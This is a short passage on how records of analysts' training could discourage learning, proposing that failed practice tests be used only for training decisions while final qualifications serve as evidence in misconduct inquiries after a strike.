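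Fear of such records could also discourage learning. Analysts may avoid optional courses, and instructors may pass everyone or keep test results vague. A unit can reduce these effects if it uses failed practice tests only to decide who needs more training and admits the final qualification as evidence in a misconduct inquiry. Investigators would then know what the analyst had shown he could do before the strike, without punishing him for mistakes he made while learning.
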